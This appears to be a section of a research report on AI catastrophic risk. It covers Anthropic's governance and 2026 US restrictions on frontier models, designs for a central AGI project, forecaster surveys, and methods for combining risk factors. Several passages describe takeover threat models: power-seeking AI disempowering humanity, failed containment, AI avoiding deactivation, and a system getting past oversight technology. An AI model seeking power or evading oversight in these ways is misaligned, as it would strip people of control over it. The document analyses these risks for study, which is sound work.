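The gap between public and unreleased models matters for consolidation because a lab's own staff can use the stronger ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who describe a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Other companies might then get products built with those models but not the models themselves.

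Restricting models to internal use would protect the public from misuse, but it would concentrate power even if the number of labs stayed the same. It also would not prevent loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face attack.

The people who govern a lab would decide how to use such models. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document in which it asked to sell shares to the public, divides control as follows:

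| Holder | Power |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (five seats) | Elects a majority of the board |
| Company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of those votes |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters only |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes on most of their shares, except where the law requires them |

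The founders' votes come from a single share that pays no dividends, so the founders keep these votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If most of the founders cannot agree, that share's votes split the same way as the public's, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trustees in October included a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on national security, and one seat was empty.

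This structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to put profit before safety. It also gives about a dozen people the final say inside the company. The trust and the founders could check each other, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

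The US government can overrule all of them, as it showed in June 2026. Early that month, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

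Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the national security concern. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Later that month OpenAI, also under pressure, limited GPT-5.6 at first to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such measures could slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

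An analysis in Just Security points out that the June order created no licensing system and that the administration could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress. Yet companies complied with restrictions that had much the same effect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit to obtain information about it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

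These events suggest that consolidation could make catastrophe either more or less likely. A government that can have a model switched off within hours could also enforce a pause, which could stop a race between American labs before anyone wins it. But a government with unpublished rules could use the same power to favour a loyal company or keep the best models for itself. The June ban also left Anthropic's American employees free to use models that the public could not, which widened the gap between the lab and everyone else.

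### Keeping the benefits without the dangers

Forethought thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of a single project matters more than the difference between one project and several. In one of its designs, a central project is allowed only to pre-train models (the first and most expensive stage of training) and test their safety. It must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which adapt them and compete to sell access. This leaves one organisation in control of how fast capabilities advance but lets many others decide how to use them.

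If the labs stay separate, a government could instead limit how far ahead any one lab can get. The leader might have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Forethought believes such measures could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely. But they would also keep rivals close behind, and in most models of competition a close race leads labs to cut safety work, so the measures would need to come with a limit on speed. More labs would also hold powerful weights, so every buyer would have to be able to protect them.

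Several owners could also share one project. Suppose five governments own it, and each has a 10 percent chance of coming under leaders who would use it to seize power. If one government controlled the project, the danger would be 10 percent. If any major use needed three votes out of five, and the five governments' politics were independent, the danger would be less than 1 percent.

Majority voting works less well for stopping a dangerous model. If each owner has a 60 percent chance of recognising the danger in time, a majority will recognise it 68 percent of the time, and at least one owner will 99 percent of the time. It would therefore be safer to let any owner halt training but require a majority to deploy a model. However, one owner could then hold up a harmless model to win concessions on something else.

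Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours an international project and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Such a project would do most to reduce the fear of foreign rivals if those rivals were members. A project limited to the United States and its allies would spread power among more governments but could still provoke China. Including China would remove more of the reason to race, but members would have to share secrets they now try to keep from each other.

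Governments also need checks on how they use AI at home. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress should have more say over major federal deployments. The Senate confirms senior officials but not every employee, which made sense when one employee could do only limited damage. An AI system that does the work of a whole department could do far more damage.

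A project with overwhelming power could ignore all these arrangements, and Forethought had not seen a plan that convincingly solved this problem. Separate companies check one another because each wants to survive, whereas a single project's leaders can change its rules. Physical control might last longer than a seat on a board. For example, a partner country that hosted half of the project's chips could switch them off, though it would have to act before the project could do without them.

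## What forecasters and surveys say about the factors

Researchers can't run an experiment to see how the number of AI projects affects existential risk, so they ask people for probabilities. Most surveys cover the overall risk, and fewer cover how much a particular factor would change it.

### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The median among the 59 who agreed to share their answers was 25 percent, and the answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Most people who work on existential risk do so because they already think it is high, so the median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

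The Forecasting Research Institute runs a broader survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

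The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares this with forecasts from four AI models, whose median was 12.3 percent. Their forecasts for the period to 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), so the models may partly repeat people's published estimates.

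Some people state a "p(doom)", their probability of doom. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Harford (2026) quotes this estimate in *The problem with P(doom)* and suggests that people who find the question too tangled "just make up a number".

| Who answered in 2026 | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
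| AI safety leaders (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel (median) | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models (median) | The same | 12.3% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% |

These answers are hard to compare because they concern different outcomes. A permanent world dictatorship that kept people alive would count only in the first row. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover would count only in the second and third.

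### Speed of progress

The panel's forecasts for different rates of AI progress are the most direct survey evidence on any of the five factors. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of the same AI catastrophe in each case:

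| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

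The survey's scenarios differ in how capable AI is in 2030, which is not quite the same as how fast takeoff is. An expert who thinks superhuman AI is dangerous however gradually it arrives would also give a higher figure for the rapid scenario. Experts may also have assumed that rapid progress would come with fierce competition. The fivefold difference by 2100 is therefore between conditional probabilities, and deliberately slowing AI down could have a smaller or larger effect.

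Each AI model also gave a forecast that assumed faster progress than its median forecast, with the best AI system in six months scoring at the 75th percentile of the model's predictions. Under that assumption, the models' probabilities of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42. AI forecasters now match top humans on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

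Other surveys record opinions about the pace of AI development rather than probability estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The poll also found widespread concern about jobs, so many of these people may want slower progress for reasons unrelated to extinction. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 25 researchers from frontier companies and academia were divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

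### Competition, consolidation and misuse

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked people in national security to weigh the risk of catastrophe against competition. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed their own threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* adds that 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. These answers suggest that many respondents think staying ahead means accepting serious danger, but they do not show how much of that danger respondents attribute to the race.

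The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The median expert expected little change from today's two, China and Russia, but saw a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight would join them if AI progress is rapid. This bears only indirectly on consolidation, because the forecast does not cover who would control the AI, and an authoritarian government can fall.

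At the February summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to take over. Respondents leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. They may have thought human takeover was more neglected, not necessarily more likely. Widely read memos at the event had also argued for giving it priority.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts expected this risk to increase substantially if language models passed certain tests of ability. This is compatible with the laboratory trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help, because the forecasts concern what more capable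 models might do.

### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters did not converge

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why estimates of the risk differ so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

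The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to notice AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between their estimates.

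The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities to act autonomously, including avoiding deactivation outside a controlled environment. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points (about 5 percent).

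A question can matter a great deal to one person and still do little to settle a dispute. The Institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a one-in-five chance that some event happens by 2030. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their chances, these average back to the starting point:

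0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 ≈ 25

The possible changes to a person's estimate, weighted by their probability, must average out to zero, because someone who expected the evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. Whichever way this question turned out, the person's estimate would remain far above a sceptic's 0.12 percent.

Most of the disagreement was about questions that will still be open in 2030. The groups differed over how long it would take AI to far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Near-term evidence can therefore help people decide what to do about particular models without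 narrowing the gap between their long-term estimates.

The gap also depended on the period and the outcome. The sceptics gave a median 30 percent chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, compared with the concerned group's 40 percent.

### Which questions are most informative

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen.

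McCaslin and colleagues scored each question as a percentage of the information a forecaster would gain from learning the final answer. A question about an event that would completely change a forecaster's mind scores low if the event is almost certain not to happen. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

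The following table lists the five best questions from the interviews and two of the popular ones, with the factor each comes closest to.

| Question | Score | Nearest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% | None in particular |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement? | 3.55% | Consolidation |
| How much revenue does deep learning earn? | 1.68% | Takeoff speed |
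| Must developers disable an AI that seeks power? | 1.59% | Oracles or agents |
| Do extinction-level pathogens become feasible? | 1.37% | Openness, through misuse |
| Does AI reach human-level intelligence? (popular) | 0.14% | Takeoff speed |
| Do governments restrict computing power? (popular) | 0.13% | Takeoff speed, through pacing |

The matches are loose. For example, AI systems could block people's bank accounts whether one company or ten had built them. Visible harms scored highest, and forecasters would learn from them that the danger is real, but not which factor caused it.

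The experts' answers are hard to interpret. They said that if AI systems deprived many people of money or votes by 2030, extinction would be more than twice as likely as if that did not happen. A reader objected that such a scare might also lower the risk by prompting governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in the 2023 debate, the concerned group expected less risk after a series of warning incidents that killed many people or did great damage. An event can reveal that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it can also make them more careful. Forecasters may weigh these two effects differently for different events.

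### Earlier estimates of policies and scenarios

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on policies to reduce AI risk. About 20 forecasters and experts took part, and five or six of them answered a typical question. The organisers built four scenarios around takeoff speed and how much labs and countries cooperate. Most questions were about steps towards catastrophe rather than catastrophe itself.

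Two of the policies concern self-improvement and open release. The first would stop language models from calling their own programming interfaces, which they might do to improve the software that lets them act as agents. The participants put the chance of this kind of self-improvement at 90 percent without the restriction and 67 percent with it. They put it at 60 percent if the United States also banned the open release of powerful models.

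The ban appears to add only seven points, but the other forecasts imply a larger effect. Participants gave a 7 percent chance that the interface restriction would exist by 2027, and a 5 percent chance that both policies would. The 67 percent therefore mostly describes worlds that have the ban as well. For the figures to fit together, the chance of self-improvement with the restriction alone would have to be

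(0.07 × 0.67 − 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.02 ≈ 0.85

On this reading, the ban on open release accounts for most of the reduction. But the calculation combines medians from very small groups, and a slight change in any median would change the result considerably.

The forecasts about competition have similar weaknesses. The median forecast was that four developers would be at the frontier when AI began to transform the world, yet participants gave at least a 51 percent chance of more than ten frontier developers in 2030. The two questions covered different dates, and different people may have answered them. Participants also expected limits on computing power to slow progress and let more developers keep up, but thought the slower progress would outweigh any extra racing.

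An earlier survey asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that each scenario was the cause. Of these, 75 replied. The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed strongly, and for every scenario at least one gave a probability of 70 percent or more.

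In that survey, 69 percent said they had become less convinced of the scenario in which a single superintelligence takes over. They might have found a fast takeoff as plausible as before but come to expect another kind of catastrophe first.

Kilian and co-authors instead broke scenarios into dimensions, including takeoff and the concentration of AI capabilities, and surveyed people about each one. The ratings can show which futures people expect, but not how much the chance of catastrophe would change if only one dimension changed.

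### How far to trust the numbers

Small differences in wording can change what a forecast means. The 2026 panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. In June, two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's organisers also revised an early report that had misdescribed answers about progress scenarios. The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

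Few questions are directly about oracles or open release. One exception is the workshop's question about banning open release, but it was about self-improvement and did not cover how openness affects misuse and safety research.

The forecasters' record on shorter-term questions does not show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed forecasts for the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while experts did better but were still too cautious. If the panel is underestimating progress too, its 10 percent for a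 rapid scenario deserves more weight than its overall figure of 5 percent.

Social influence may also affect the estimates. Field (2025) observes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that online debate has begun to turn tribal. In the 2023 debate, both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks people might just follow their group, but that they would more likely take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new information.

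Forecasts of extinction are especially hard to score. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the concerned group put it at 20 percent. If humanity reaches 2100 without one, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88 percent and the concerned group 80 percent, so the evidence would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25. Most of the 2023 study's shorter-term questions will resolve in 2030, but the Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

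## How to combine the factors into one probability

Expert forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Multiplying that ratio by similar ones for competition and openness would be a mistake, because factors can be dependent, meaning that one makes another more likely. Some of the danger attributed to rapid progress, for example, may come from the competition that tends to accompany it. Factors can also interact, meaning that one does more harm when another is present.

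### How the factors depend on one another

Five factors form ten pairs, and ten factors would form 45. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, find that most current risk models simply assume independence between their inputs, and that this is seldom justified. The links that matter most here are these:

| Change | What it affects | How |
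|---|---|---|
| Faster takeoff | Consolidation | A lead of a few months becomes a large gap before rivals can catch up |
| Fiercer competition | Takeoff speed | Labs move computing power from safety and customers to capability research |
| Fiercer competition | Oracles or agents | Companies that sell slower, safer oracles lose customers |
| Open release | Competition | Followers catch up, so leads shrink |
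| Open release | Oracles or agents | Anyone can turn a downloaded oracle into an agent |
| Consolidation | Competition | Fewer rivals remain, though foreign ones may try harder |
| Consolidation | Openness | A monopoly can keep its best models to itself |

Some factors affect each other. Competition speeds up takeoff, and in Gan's race model, labs race harder when they expect a short takeoff.

The 2023 contest entry *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates how takeoff speed affects consolidation. Among futures with intense competition that end in an AI catastrophe, it puts the chance that a single AI dominates at 60 percent if takeoff is fast and 30 percent if it is slow. With mild competition, the chances are 75 and 50 percent. The reasoning is that if the leader needs less than a year to go from human-level AI to unbeatable dominance, a rival more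 than a year behind cannot catch up.

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sorts five scenarios, each with two endings, by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. In one ending of its *Plateau* scenario, a lab makes a breakthrough in 2027, and an open-weight company matches it four months later. The company trains its model to resist harmful modification, but outsiders soon break this safeguard and hackers use the model. The United States, the European Union and China then ban open publication of large models, and small businesses pay closed providers for protection. In this ending, open release reduces the leading lab's advantage at first, but the backlash sends customers back to closed companies.

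In CFG's *Big AI* scenario, a crisis over faked videos pushes the United States to restrict open models, and a few firms take control of the market. CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so they illustrate how the factors might be linked but not how likely each link is. CFG's *Plateau* scenario has progress stalling during 2026, which did not happen.

### A worked example with two factors

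Suppose only two factors matter, a fast takeoff and intense competition, and each has a probability of one half. All the numbers here are invented.

| Takeoff | Competition | Risk of catastrophe | Probability of this world if the factors are independent | Probability if they tend to coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Mild | 5% | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Fast | Mild | 15% | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Slow | Intense | 10% | 0.25 | 0.1 |
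| Fast | Intense | 40% | 0.25 | 0.4 |

To find the total risk, multiply the risk in each kind of world by the probability of that world, and add up the results.

Independent: 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 17.5 percent

Coinciding: 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 20.5 percent

The total rises because the most dangerous combination is now more likely, even though each factor is as likely as before and the risk within each combination is unchanged. If the risk with both factors were 20 percent instead of 40, the total would be 12.5 percent with or without the dependence.

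Suppose a forecaster learns that takeoff will be fast. If the factors tend to coincide, so that four out of five fast worlds also have intense competition, the risk is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 40 = 35 percent. In slow worlds it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percent. The risk is therefore 29 percentage points higher in fast worlds.

A government that could set only the speed of takeoff would change the risk by less than 29 points. The probability of intense competition would be one half at either speed, so the risk would be (15 + 40) / 2 = 27.5 percent with a fast takeoff and (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5 percent with a slow one. The causal effect of takeoff speed is therefore 20 points. The other nine points come from competition, which slowing takeoff would not reduce.

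This assumes that takeoff speed doesn't affect competition. If the two coincided only because a fast takeoff makes labs race, slowing takeoff would also reduce competition, and the effect would be the full 29 points. If each affects the other, as Gan's model suggests, the effect is probably somewhere in between.

The example also has an interaction, because the two factors together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. How much more depends on how one combines the separate effects:

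| Rule for combining them | Predicted risk with both factors |
|---|---|
| Add the increases in percentage points (5 + 10 + 5) | 20% |
| Multiply the odds ratios | 27% |
| Multiply the risk ratios (5 × 3 × 2) | 30% |
| Risk assumed in the example | 40% |

Statisticians often prefer odds because multiplying them can never give a probability above 100 percent. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A risk of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. A fast takeoff alone raises the odds to 15 to 85, which is 3.35 times as high, and competition alone raises them to 10 to 90, or 2.11 times as high. Multiplying gives 0.053 × 3.35 × 2.11 = 0.373. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the combined risk is 0.373 / 1.373, or about 27 percent.

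Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an interaction in the odds need not appear in the probabilities. The reverse is also true. If the risk with both factors were exactly 27 percent, there would be no interaction in the odds, but the risk would exceed the 20 percent from adding percentage points. Percentage points usually matter more than odds for decisions. In the example, slowing takeoff lowers the risk by 30 percentage points when competition is intense but by only 10 when it is mild.

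Interaction also makes the benefits of different policies overlap. Making every takeoff slow, with competition unchanged, lowers the total of 20.5 percent by 13 points. Making all competition mild, with speed unchanged, lowers it by 10.5 points. Doing both lowers it by 15.5 points, to 5 percent, rather than by the 23.5 points that the two benefits add up to.

### Multi-step products

The best-known method breaks one path to catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Like most published estimates, it doesn't start from a table of worlds. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method with six premises for the period up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

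| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
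| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

These probabilities already reflect several of the five factors. Carlsmith gives the second premise a 20 percent chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without such agents. Competition affects the fourth premise, since Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to deploy risky systems first and put pressure on the rest. Takeoff speed affects the fifth, because a slow takeoff gives people more chance to contain the damage. But each premise has a single probability that averages over fast and slow takeoffs. To isolate the effect of speed, someone would have to estimate and multiply the probabilities separately for each.

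Multiplying the factors is appropriate only if every one is necessary for the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and so on into a universal formula, because a zero for any factor would make the whole risk zero. An oracle would score zero for direct access to the world, yet it can still do harm through people who act on its answers.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to its possible causes, which it joins with logical gates. An AND gate requires all the causes below it to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the method.

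Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built such a tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
2. Someone builds an AI capable of it.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

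Further branches explain how each condition could come about. Containment, for example, has separate branches for fast and slow takeoffs, and one way to strengthen it is to restrict the AI to answering questions. People might fail to make the goals safe because they never try, because their theory is wrong, because they make a mistake in carrying it out, because somebody interferes, or for some other reason.

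If those five causes were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If haste caused all five, so that they always occurred together, the chance would be only 10 percent. When causes tend to coincide, an OR gate is less likely to trigger and an AND gate is more likely to. Assuming independence can therefore make the final probability too high or too low, depending on which gates affect it most.

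Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain. Their tree still shows how one change can affect several branches. An AI built earlier would run on weaker computers, so its takeoff might be slower and easier to contain, but researchers would have had less time to make its goals safe. Someone who estimated the probability of each branch separately could miss this connection.

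Barrett and Baum mark two gates "AND/OR?" because they don't know which type is right. That uncertainty can matter more than the input probabilities. Suppose two independent safety measures each have a 30 percent chance of failing. The chance of disaster is 9 percent if either measure is enough to keep people safe, but 51 percent if both are needed.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain event or quantity, and arrows run from each node to the nodes that depend on it. Each node's probabilities have to be estimated only for the states of the nodes that point to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses these networks to represent attacks, partly because they make a model's assumptions easy to see.

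The worked example can be drawn as a network with nodes for competition, takeoff speed and catastrophe. An arrow runs from competition to takeoff speed, and both have arrows to catastrophe. The network needs seven numbers: the probability of intense competition (0.5), the probability of a fast takeoff if competition is intense (0.8) or mild (0.2), and the probability of catastrophe for each of the four combinations of competition and takeoff speed. The same numbers also show how evidence about takeoff speed changes the estimate of competition. If takeoff turns out to be fast, the probability that competition is intense rises from 50 to 80 percent.

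To calculate the effect of a policy that sets takeoff speed, an analyst deletes the arrow from competition to speed and fixes the speed by hand. The difference in risk is then 20 points, compared with 29 if the analyst only observes the speed. This method works only if the arrows represent causes.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the most ambitious attempt to map the whole debate in this way. It extends Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The map covers routes to high-level machine intelligence, takeoff, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, the effects of safety research, and ways of losing control. Users can enter probabilities in its software and see what they imply. An arrow between two nodes means that learning about one should change the estimate for the other, whether or not one causes the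 other. The map is therefore better for working out what a belief implies than for predicting the effect of a policy.

The number of probabilities a Bayesian network needs grows quickly as factors are added. With five yes-or-no factors, analysts must estimate the risk of catastrophe for each of 32 combinations. If each factor can also depend on all those before it, the factors need another 31 probabilities. Analysts can reduce the number by leaving out arrows, but they assume some independence with each arrow they omit. Ordinary networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show that competition and speed affect each other. Analysts can address this by giving each factor a separate node for every year, but that multiplies the number of inputs.

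### Lists of ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the usual argument around and ask how humanity could come through. They describe four ways:

- technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment: powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity;
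- oversight: people reliably detect and disable AI that would destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the previous ways have already failed. If each way has a 50 percent chance of success, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each a 10 percent chance of success gets a risk of 66 percent, while an optimist who gives each 90 percent gets 0.01 percent. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the optimist's, but their chances of survival differ only by a factor of about three.

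Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance would still have to believe that, if neither happens, alignment or oversight would work more than 75 percent of the time to keep the risk below 5 percent.

The four ways are not independent. Fierce competition can weaken three of them together, because it makes a ban harder and leaves less time for alignment and oversight. Success in one way can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is then alarmed enough to ban further research, so better oversight early on removes the chance of a cultural plateau. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

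### Separating the routes

The contest entry instead starts with an overall probability of catastrophe and works out which routes account for it. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38 percent chance that some disaster would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and, if one did, a 46 percent chance that AI would be the cause. Multiplying these gives about a 17 percent chance of such a disaster from AI. The entry divides this by 65 percent, its probability of human-level AI by 2070, to get a 26 percent chance if such AI arrives by then.

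A tree then divides those catastrophes by competition, takeoff speed, whether one AI or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. Each of the sixteen resulting kinds of world has two estimates, the probability that loss of control is the cause and the probability that the catastrophe is permanent. The first estimate ranges from 1 to 70 percent. Adding up the probabilities of permanent catastrophe gives the 5.7 percent for loss of control and 6.0 percent for other causes.

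Separating the routes helps because a factor can raise the risk from one and lower it from another, as consolidation may do for misuse and lock-in. But every branch is conditional on a catastrophe, so the tree does not show whether a factor makes one more likely. Its branches imply that 42 percent of catastrophes follow a fast takeoff. If 42 percent of all futures with human-level AI also had a fast takeoff, the risk would be the same at either speed. If only 20 percent of them did, an overall risk of 26 percent would mean a risk of about 55 percent (0.42 × 26 / 0.20) for a fast takeoff and 19 percent for a slow one.

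The 26 percent also covers only disasters that kill many people, while the routes include a stable dictatorship, which need not. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this gap by keeping two terms apart:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without such a catastrophe)

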